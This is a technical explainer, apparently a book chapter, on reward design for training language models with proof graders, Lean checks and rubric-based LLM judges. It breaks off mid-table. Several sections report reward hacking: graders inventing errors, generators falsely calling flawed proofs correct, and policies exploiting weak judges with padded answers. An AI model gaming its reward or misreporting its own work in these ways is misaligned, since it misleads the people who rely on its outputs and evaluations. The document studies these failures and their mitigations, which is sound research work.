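Rahman and colleagues did find a version that worked. Their reward model assessed every step and wrote explanations of its judgements, but the policy's reward depended only on the final verdict and a strict format check. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when it was rewarded for matching known answers. The written explanations seem to have mattered most. On three of the benchmarks, accuracy was 41.1% with explanations, 34.0% when the reward model marked the steps without explaining, and 33.5% when it gave only a verdict.

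### A grader for proofs

DeepSeek took a similar approach to proofs in a model it released in November 2025. Its grader writes an assessment of the whole proof and ends with one score. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, define three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or severe gaps

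The grader sees no reference solution. To train it, DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample. DeepSeek trained the grader by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big)$$

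where $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ the grader's. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the assessment has the required parts and 0 otherwise. For a proof that the experts scored 0.5, the grader earns 1 if it agrees and 0.5 if it answers 0 or 1.

This reward has a loophole, because it depends on the score and ignores the reasons. A grader that gives a flawed proof the correct score of 0 earns full reward even if it invents the error it reports. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of the grader's assessments to provide its training data. The grader's reward then became

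$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_{\text{score}}$ is the earlier term $1-|s'-s|$, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating, between 0 and 1. Because the terms multiply, a correct score with an invented error now earns nothing. The average rating of the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. (The meta-verifier produced these ratings and had also supplied the reward, so they may overstate the improvement.)

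### Rewarding honesty about one's own proof

The policy that writes the proofs, which DeepSeek calls the generator, also has to assess its own work. Without training for this, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. DeepSeek had it write a proof $Y$ followed by a self-assessment $Z$, and rewarded both:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z\big),\qquad R_Z=R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

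$R_Y$ is the grader's score $s$ for the proof, and $s'$ is now the score the generator gives itself. If the format is right and the meta-verifier gives accurate self-assessments full marks, the rewards are:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Says it is correct | 1 |
| Correct | Says it has fatal errors | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Reports them | $0.38+0.24=0.62$ |
| Minor errors | Says it is correct | At most $0.38+0.12=0.50$ |
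| Fatal errors | Reports them | 0.24 |
| Fatal errors | Says it is correct | 0 |

An honest self-assessment always increases the reward, but never enough for a flawed proof to receive more than a correct one. The self-assessment also provides a training signal on problems that the generator can't solve. If eight proofs all have fatal errors and the generator admits this in two of its self-assessments, the rewards are 0.24 twice and 0 six times. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if two of the eight proofs had been correct. On such problems, the generator learns to recognise a failed proof, but not how to find a correct one.

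### New grading data from harder proofs

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, and the grader needs new examples to keep up. Expert labels for such proofs take a lot of time. DeepSeek automated the labelling:

1. The grader writes $n$ independent assessments of a new proof.
2. For each assessment that reports an error, the meta-verifier gives $m$ opinions. The assessment counts as valid if most of them confirm the error.
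3. If at least $k$ valid assessments give the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no assessment reports a genuine error, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Repeating the assessment helps because only a few of the attempts need to find an error. If one assessment finds a certain error with probability 0.1, at least one of 32 finds it with probability $1-0.9^{32}=0.97$. Confirming a reported error is also easier than finding it. DeepSeek alternated between training the grader and training the generator, and in the last two rounds automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. DeepSeek reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements.

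The calculation assumes that the assessments are independent. If the grader can't recognise a certain kind of error, it misses that error however many assessments it writes, and the loop labels the flawed proof as correct.

### Competition results

For competitions, DeepSeek combined the trained model with a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and assessed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs in light of the criticism, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 assessments. Experts graded the final proofs:

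| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, gold-medal level |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and partial credit for another, gold-medal level |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates in North America | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

These results depend on the search as well as the training. In a test without revision, on 91 problems from DeepSeek's own collection, the model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested. But DeepSeek's final grader scored the proofs, and the model had been trained to score well with graders of this kind, so the comparison probably favours it.

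### NVIDIA's recipe for the 2026 olympiad

In September 2026, NVIDIA published a gold-medal system that uses a simpler version of DeepSeek's reward. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters. They kept 9,597 proof problems that it solved in one to three of four attempts, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These problems are the most likely to give GRPO a mixture of successes and failures.

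A language model also graded the proofs during training, on 16 of the run's 272 machines. It was probably the same DeepSeek model. The weights changed from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0, which leaves

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_Y$$

According to *Nemotron-3-Labs-Ultra-Math-RL*, NVIDIA's documentation for the trained model, the prompts still ask for a self-evaluation, but the accuracy of that evaluation no longer affects the reward. NVIDIA also fine-tuned a separate copy of Nemotron on 414,890 examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. About 70% of them were assessments of proofs or checks of such assessments, so the training data still included DeepSeek's idea of having a second grader check the first.

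The competition system combined both trained models with the original. In the first round, the three models wrote 384 proofs per problem, and the two trained models each assessed every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 assessments gave it full marks. At the 2026 IMO, official graders awarded it 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. A system can therefore reach a gold-medal score without being trained with a reward for self-assessment, but the result doesn't show whether that reward would have helped.

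Reinforcement learning improved the model. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, a search using only the original model scored 162, and one using only the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 180. The full combination scored 188. Each model also graded its own proofs during the search, so part of the gain may come from better grading.

Moshkov and colleagues tested the models as graders on 300 difficult proofs, using the verdicts of three other companies' models as the reference:

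| Grader and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 assessments | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning model, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned model, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained models, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained models, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strictest rule suits the search because accepting a wrong proof ends work on the problem. Rejecting a correct proof only causes a delay, since the proof stays in the pool. The rule would work less well as a training reward because four out of five correct proofs would earn nothing.

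Even the strictest rule accepted a proof that deserved no points. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion, but all three NVIDIA models gave it full marks in all 24 assessments. At the olympiad, NVIDIA's graders and the three outside models also gave too much credit to the proofs of the two hardest problems, so both groups estimated a total of about 32 points. If a grader used in training consistently misses an error like this, the policy can earn full reward every time it repeats the invalid argument.

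### What Lean can and can't guarantee

A formal proof checker, by contrast, rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. Lean, the most widely used checker in this research, is a programming language in which a proof is a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic reduces the goal to simpler ones, and a small core program checks that the complete proof follows from the rules of logic. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement is true. Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2.

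But somebody has to translate the problem into Lean, and Lean can't check whether the translation means the same as the original. Suppose the problem is to prove that for every number $n$ there is a prime larger than $n$. A careless translation might require only one number $n$ with a prime larger than it. The numbers 2 and 3 prove this version, and Lean correctly accepts the proof, although it doesn't prove the original. A policy rewarded for such proofs learns to prove the wrong statements.

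Translating the proof causes the opposite error. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of an ordinary written proof into Lean, then uses Lean to label the step. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but it gets the label "incorrect" because the translation refers to the corresponding theorem in Lean's library in a form that Lean doesn't accept.

When the policy writes its proofs directly in Lean, this second problem disappears, and Lean can supply process rewards without human labels or sampled continuations. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give every tactic in a successful proof a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get −0.1. Later tactics count as failures even if Lean reports no error in them, because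 they build on an invalid step. The method takes each tactic's reward, subtracts the share of attempts that succeeded, and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token usually names the tactic, so it largely determines what kind of step follows.

Take eight attempts at a theorem, two of them successful. GRPO gives the successful proofs an advantage of +1.73 and the failed ones −0.58, and the success rate to subtract is 0.25. The advantages at the first token of each tactic are then:

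| Tactic | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| In a successful proof | $1.73+(1-0.25)$ | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the error | $-0.58+(-0.05-0.25)$ | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the error on | $-0.58+(-0.1-0.25)$ | −0.93 |

Most of the extra reward repeats the overall result, and the location of the error changes it by only 0.05. This difference matters more when all eight attempts fail. GRPO's own advantages are then 0, but sound tactics still get −0.05 and faulty ones −0.1, so the policy learns to avoid the faulty ones more strongly. A failed proof also can't earn a bonus by adding harmless steps, because every reward in it is negative.

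Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers this way. The results for one of them, STP-Lean, show the share of theorems it proved at least once in 32 or 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains mostly competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics:

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
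| Reward for the whole proof only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Rewards for the proof and its tactics | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

For the other prover, the tactic rewards added 0.4 to 1.0 points over the whole-proof reward. These gains are small, and some are within the variation between repeated tests, but the tactic rewards need almost no extra computation because Lean has to check every proof anyway.

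Checking proofs in Lean is slow, so some developers bring back a learned grader to save time. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter prover using both Lean checks and learned predictions of their results. Lean supplied the reward for about 43% of the rollouts. The prover solved 62.2% of the MiniF2F problems on the first attempt, compared with 62.4% when Lean checked everything, and training took 31% less time. Cutting Lean's time limit from 60 to 13 seconds per proof saved the same amount of time but lowered the result to 59.8%. Unlike Lean, however, the learned predictions can reward an invalid proof.

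Outside mathematics, Lean can check only conditions that somebody can state formally. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to reward the stages of software tasks, but a language model still judges the conditions that require interpretation.

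## Grading expert answers against rubrics: medicine, law and finance

Most medical, legal and financial questions have no single correct answer that a program could check a response against, but experts can often write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. An answer earns 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units rather than the 780 that the formula yields, and 4 for explaining why a partial dose is safer. Items worth fewer points cover the arithmetic and the patient's data, and an answer loses points if it ignores the risk of overcorrection.

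A language model acting as the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, combines the verdicts like this:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0}w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so meeting one lowers the score. With weights of 5, 3 and −4, a response that meets the first and third criteria scores $(5-4)/8=0.125$, and one that meets only the first scores $5/8=0.625$.

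PRBench, a similar benchmark for law and finance, rescales the total so that it always lies between 0 and 1. The same two responses then score 0.42 and 0.75. GRPO produces the same advantages from either formula, because on any one prompt PRBench's score is the other score multiplied by a constant and shifted.

### Twelve judges, three policies

Grading every criterion of every rollout takes many calls to a language model, so the price of the judge matters. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how good the judge has to be. They studied errors the judges made themselves, whereas Plesner's earlier experiments on programming used artificial errors.

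The researchers screened 52 models and selected twelve as training judges. They used these judges to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and the largest on PRBench as well. Training used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and took over 11,000 H100 GPU-hours. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference judges. The researchers measured how well each training judge agreed with them on a fixed set of answers, and later used them to grade the trained policies on other tasks.

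The table shows results for some of the judges on HealthBench's hard tasks. Agreement is the F1 score, which is 1 if a judge accepts exactly the criteria the reference accepts, and lower if the judge accepts any others or misses any.

| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
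| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Excluding Qwen3 8B and LFM2 24B, the ten judges had agreement between 0.60 and 0.83, yet the 8B policies trained with them all scored between 0.27 and 0.34. In finance, the order was partly reversed. GPT oss 120B had an agreement of 0.76 and its policy scored 0.38, while Qwen3 Next 80B had an agreement of 0.66 and its policy scored 0.45. (The untrained policy scored 0.23.) Length may have distorted this comparison. All the PRBench policies learned to write answers close to the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of training the limit cut off 96% of the answers from the finance policy trained with GPT oss 120B.

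The smaller policies were much more sensitive to the judge. On a mixture of hard and ordinary HealthBench tasks, training raised the 1.7B policy above its untrained score of 0.29 with only three of the eleven judges (the two Gemma models and Gemini 3 Flash). With LFM2 24B as the judge, the same policy's answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one.

The strangest result came when Qwen3 8B judged a policy that had started as the same model. The judge agreed with the reference judges as closely as Gemma 4 26B did, but training halved the policy's score. A bias towards its own writing can't fully explain the drop, since the 4B and 1.7B policies it judged also ended below their starting scores. Qwen3 8B failed to return a verdict on 8% of the criteria in the screening test, which may have contributed, but the cause remains unknown.

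### What the grading costs

Plesner and colleagues measured the cost of grading on a sample of HealthBench tasks that averaged 11.6 criteria each. The reference judges graded one criterion per call, and the training judges graded up to three.

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 responses | Tokens per response | Calls per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT oss 20B | $0.08 | 6,157 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | 5,514 | 4.3 |
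| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | 5,498 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | 17,093 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | 21,321 | 11.6 |

At these rates, grading the 96,000 rollouts from a 100-step training run would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6, $43 with Gemma 4 26B and $8 with GPT oss 20B. Opus cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B mostly because of its higher price per token, since it used only about four times as many tokens.

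Gemma 4 26B cut the cost of grading by an average of 98.8% across medicine, law and finance, compared with the reference judges. Policies trained with it scored an average of 0.010 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison, and achieved 95% of the best judge's improvement over no training. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing these results, so they also tried choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, which requires no training runs. This rule cut the cost by 99.7%, but the average gap in scores grew to 0.027 and the policies achieved 82% of the improvement. On the mixed HealthBench tasks, the gap was 0.062 and the policies achieved only 46% of the possible improvement.

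No run used a reference judge for training, so the savings are measured against judges whose value for training is unknown. A policy trained with Opus might have done better than any of these. The best available evidence on this comes from Grok 4.20, the most expensive of the twelve, which cost about ten times as much as Gemma 4 26B in the screening. The 8B policy trained with Grok scored 0.46 on the mixed HealthBench tasks and the one trained with Gemma scored 0.45, but Gemma's was ahead by 0.02 on the hard tasks. The experiment didn't repeat runs with different random seeds, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance. It also didn't test policies above 8 billion parameters.

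### Why agreement is a poor guide

GRPO compares each rollout only with the others on the same prompt. A judge's grades can therefore differ often from the reference and still give the right training signal, as long as the errors affect all the rollouts equally.

For example, two judges might grade four rollouts against a rubric with two equally weighted criteria. In the reference grades, only rollouts 1 and 2 meet the first criterion, and none meets the second. Judge X wrongly marks the second criterion as met in all four. Judge Y makes only two mistakes, marking the first criterion as unmet in rollout 1 and as met in rollout 3.

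| | Correct verdicts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 of 8 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Judge X | 4 of 8 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Judge Y | 6 of 8 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |

Judge Y is right more often than Judge X, three quarters of the time rather than half, but its advantages are uncorrelated with the correct ones, while Judge X's are exactly correct.

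*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In GRPO, bias that all rollouts share cancels when the group's mean score is subtracted. Noise mostly slows learning, as it does with rule-based checks. Bias that depends on the response, such as higher scores for longer answers, is the dangerous part because the policy can increase it. An F1 score doesn't separate these errors and ignores the weights of the criteria.

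Agreement is still somewhat informative about policy scores. When Plesner and colleagues left out the Qwen3 8B judge, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores linked to the choice of judge, and F1 for 47%. For 8B policies alone, with the collapsed run included, F1 accounted for only 7%.

A reward model can even rank every pair of answers correctly and be a slow teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model places the answers that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

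$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with different graders, using an existing reward model as the true reward. One grader was the true reward with its scores squeezed together, which kept the ranking perfect but reduced the variance to 0.11. Another ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's answers correctly but had a variance of 0.63, and it raised the true reward considerably faster. Across all the graders, the gain in true reward after one pass over the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with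 a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more in long runs, where gains from an inaccurate grader level off sooner and may reverse.

These runs used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline as GRPO does but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division would undo a uniform narrowing of the scores, so the effect should be weaker under GRPO. But the division still can't separate rollouts that have the same score.

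### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good answer among four, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one of the right ones.

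The benchmark predicts how well reward models perform much better for some uses than for others. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to a range of test questions, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. This makes sense because picking an answer requires only a correct ranking, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this task.

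In training, however, a reward model's benchmark score was a poor guide to results. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train one policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level, roughly 60. Some top-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. The benchmark's predecessor, the original RewardBench, was an even worse guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that the top models' scores on it correlated negatively with training results.

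### Who writes the rubric

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, but having them do this for tens of thousands of prompts is expensive. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics instead, usually with a reference answer to work from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In the runs below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up weighted verdicts on the separate criteria.

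| What the judge used | Score on 1,000 HealthBench tasks |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer helped about equally, and a rubric written from the reference answer helped most. Rubrics fitted to the prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria. The weights given to the criteria seem less important. In another test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

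Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important, which fits the earlier result with a cheap judge. Across judges of different sizes, policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 when the judge had a rubric and between 0.220 and 0.254 when it didn't, with the largest gain for the smallest judge.

In 2026, other researchers tried to do without reference answers. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a rubric from the prompt alone, and a smaller model write programs to check exact requirements such as word counts. The reward is

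$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha\,s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the rubric score, $s_c$ the share of programs that the response passes, and $s_g$ a judge's overall rating. The overall rating is there because criteria scored one at a time can miss whether a response works as a whole. The weight $\alpha$ falls during training. Four policies gained between 4.7 and 8.7 points on average over five tests of writing and instruction following. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, likewise cites work in which rubrics combined with answer checking did better than either alone.

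In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the rubric writer and the judge together. One model writes a rubric for a prompt, and the other uses it to choose between two responses. Each gets a reward of 1 if the choice matches the preference recorded in the data, and the judge gets extra for following the required format. The two models train in turn, so that neither has to adapt to the other while it is changing. The judge trains first because the writer's rubrics vary widely early on and its updates are noisier. The pair beat earlier methods by 4.7% on average on reward-model benchmarks. But the writer's reward has the same weakness as answer matching in mathematics, since a poor rubric receives full reward whenever the judge happens to choose correctly.

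### Where rubrics fail

Even experts often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases graded by two or more physicians, who split on 22.5% of them. Differences in how strict the physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%; the rest was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer prompts might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but when physicians split, a judge cannot agree with all of them.

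A policy can learn to exploit the errors of a weak judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT oss 120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly begun to accept were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o mini and stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT oss 120B. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds. The most common error was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

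This conflicts with the cheap-judge result less than it might seem to, because GPT oss 120B is itself an open model that costs a tiny fraction of what Claude Opus costs. The Gemma judges are cheaper still. A developer can use a cheap judge if it grades well, but may discover that it grades poorly only by training with it.

A stronger judge can't make up for gaps in the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy, but models that graded without it preferred the original one. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded including a particular piece of information, so adding more claims usually raised the score even when some were wrong.

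A weighted sum of criteria can also let small merits outweigh a serious fault, the problem Microsoft's gate addresses. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric rewards, describes a stricter remedy, in which a response earns a reward only if it meets every criterion.

Exploitation may also appear only late in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy on HealthBench's hard tasks. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The HealthBench runs of Plesner and colleagues lasted about 100 steps and included no specific test for reward hacking. Steps in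 different experiments aren't equivalent, but longer runs could well have revealed larger differences between the judges.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the same trick wouldn't earn a reward every time. They used the same reduced rubric for all the rollouts on a prompt, because GRPO compares those rollouts' scores with one another. Late in training, random omission raised the average score from 28.2% to as much as 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% in science. The science score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins, and a developer could combine this with random omission.

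## Language models as judges of open-ended answers: DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

Most of the judges in the rubric experiments were existing models that the researchers prompted but didn't train further. In 2026, DeepSeek and NVIDIA trained their judges. DeepSeek had the policy grade its own rollouts, while NVIDIA trained a separate reward model as large as the policy, with 550 billion parameters. Both are generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a score, and they grade answers that a program can't check.

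### A policy that grades itself

DeepSeek had published a forerunner, the 27-billion-parameter reward model DeepSeek-GRM, in April 2025. It writes principles that suit the question, critiques each answer against them, and then scores the answer. Its assessments vary between attempts, so DeepSeek could make the judgement more accurate by sampling several and adding up the scores.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, did without a separate judge. It compared its own answers in pairs, using rubrics. Moonshot first taught K2 to judge by fine-tuning it on preference data, and during reinforcement learning kept updating the judge with rollouts from tasks that have checkable results. If the judge prefers the wrong one of two solutions to an equation, for example, the answer key exposes the mistake. This ties the judge's sense of good reasoning to something outside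 the model. Its judgement of stories benefits only if the skill transfers, because stories have no answer key. K2's rubrics also discouraged disclaimers and hedging, and Moonshot warned that the model might therefore sound too certain. (InstructGPT's labellers had caused the opposite problem.)

DeepSeek's 2026 model has 1.6 trillion parameters in its larger version, V4-Pro, and uses 49 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes what happens after pre-training:

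1. For each domain, such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks or instruction following, DeepSeek fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on examples.
2. It trains each copy with GRPO, which produces a specialist. Rules and tests supply the reward where they can. Elsewhere, the policy judges its own rollouts against rubrics.
3. It combines more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation.

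R1 used two scalar reward models for general requests, but V4 uses none. Reinforcement learning also trains V4 to judge answers. The same weights write and judge the answers, so the model can use what it has learned about reasoning when it judges. DeepSeek says that this makes the scores very robust and that a small but diverse set of human annotations is enough. Its description of the pipeline doesn't give the size of that set, the formula that turns a judgment into a reward, or a comparison with a scalar reward model, so these claims are hard to check.

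The reward also controls how long V4 reasons. The model has one mode that answers without reasoning, a Think High mode that reasons at length, and a Think Max mode that reasons for as long as is useful. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for these modes, each with its own length penalty and maximum text length. With a single penalty, it would have had to make the same compromise between speed and accuracy for all users. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, V4-Pro scores 31.7% without reasoning, 94.0% in Think High and 95.2% in Think Max. On Apex, a set of harder problems, it scores 0.4%, 27.4% and 38.3%. The penalties don't account for all of these differences, since Think Max also gets a special instruction to be thorough.

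### NVIDIA's separate judge

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a longer pipeline:

1. NVIDIA fine-tunes the pre-trained model on examples. For chat, an earlier generative reward model picks the best of several candidate answers.
2. One reinforcement learning run covers all kinds of tasks together, from mathematics and programming to safety and chat.
3. NVIDIA trains more than ten specialist teachers. The chat teacher learns from the new reward model.
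4. After a brief warm-up, on-policy distillation combines the teachers' skills in one model.
5. NVIDIA trains new teachers from the result and distils a second time.

The new reward model, which NVIDIA calls a GenRM and has released publicly, starts from the model that step 1 produces. NVIDIA chose a model this large because it had seen bigger policies exploit reward models more often, especially when the reward models were smaller or weaker. Reward models that reason before scoring had reduced the problem, but many failures remained.

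*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a much smaller model in the same family, gives the details of the method. There, NVIDIA turned Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, into the judge. The judge reads a conversation and two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and then predicts three numbers: a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response ($h_1$ and $h_2$), and a ranking $r$ from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). GRPO trains it with the reward

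$$R=-10\,I_{\text{format}}-|h_1-h_1^*|-|h_2-h_2^*|-|r-r^*|$$

where the starred values are the labels in the data and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format. If the labels are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, a judge that predicts 4, 3 and 3 earns −2. A perfect prediction earns 0. Nothing in the formula checks the written reasoning, a loophole that DeepSeek had closed in its proof grader with a second model.

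The labels came from HelpSteer3, which contains human-annotated comparisons, and from some of 140,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena. NVIDIA added synthetic safety data and showed the judge every pair in both orders so that it wouldn't learn to favour one position. For Ultra's judge, NVIDIA again rewarded correct scores and rankings and used more data, but doesn't list the sources.

Ultra's judge can also follow principles that NVIDIA puts in the prompt. It scores the two responses on each principle and then overall, and only the overall scores count towards the reward. NVIDIA trained the chat teacher in several rounds and looked for weaknesses after each. It could then target these with new prompts and principles without retraining the judge.

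### From pairs to one reward

GRPO needs one number per rollout, but this judge scores two at a time. Nano's training used 16 rollouts per prompt, which form 120 pairs. To save computation, NVIDIA arranged the rollouts in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons. Each rollout then appears once in first position and once in second, and its reward is the average of its two scores. If the two scores in a pair are equal, the ranking breaks the tie:

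$$h_1\leftarrow h_1+(3.5-r),\qquad h_2\leftarrow h_2+(r-3.5)$$

With four rollouts, for example, the judge might return these results:

| Comparison | Scores | Ranking | Scores after tiebreak |
|---|---|---|---|
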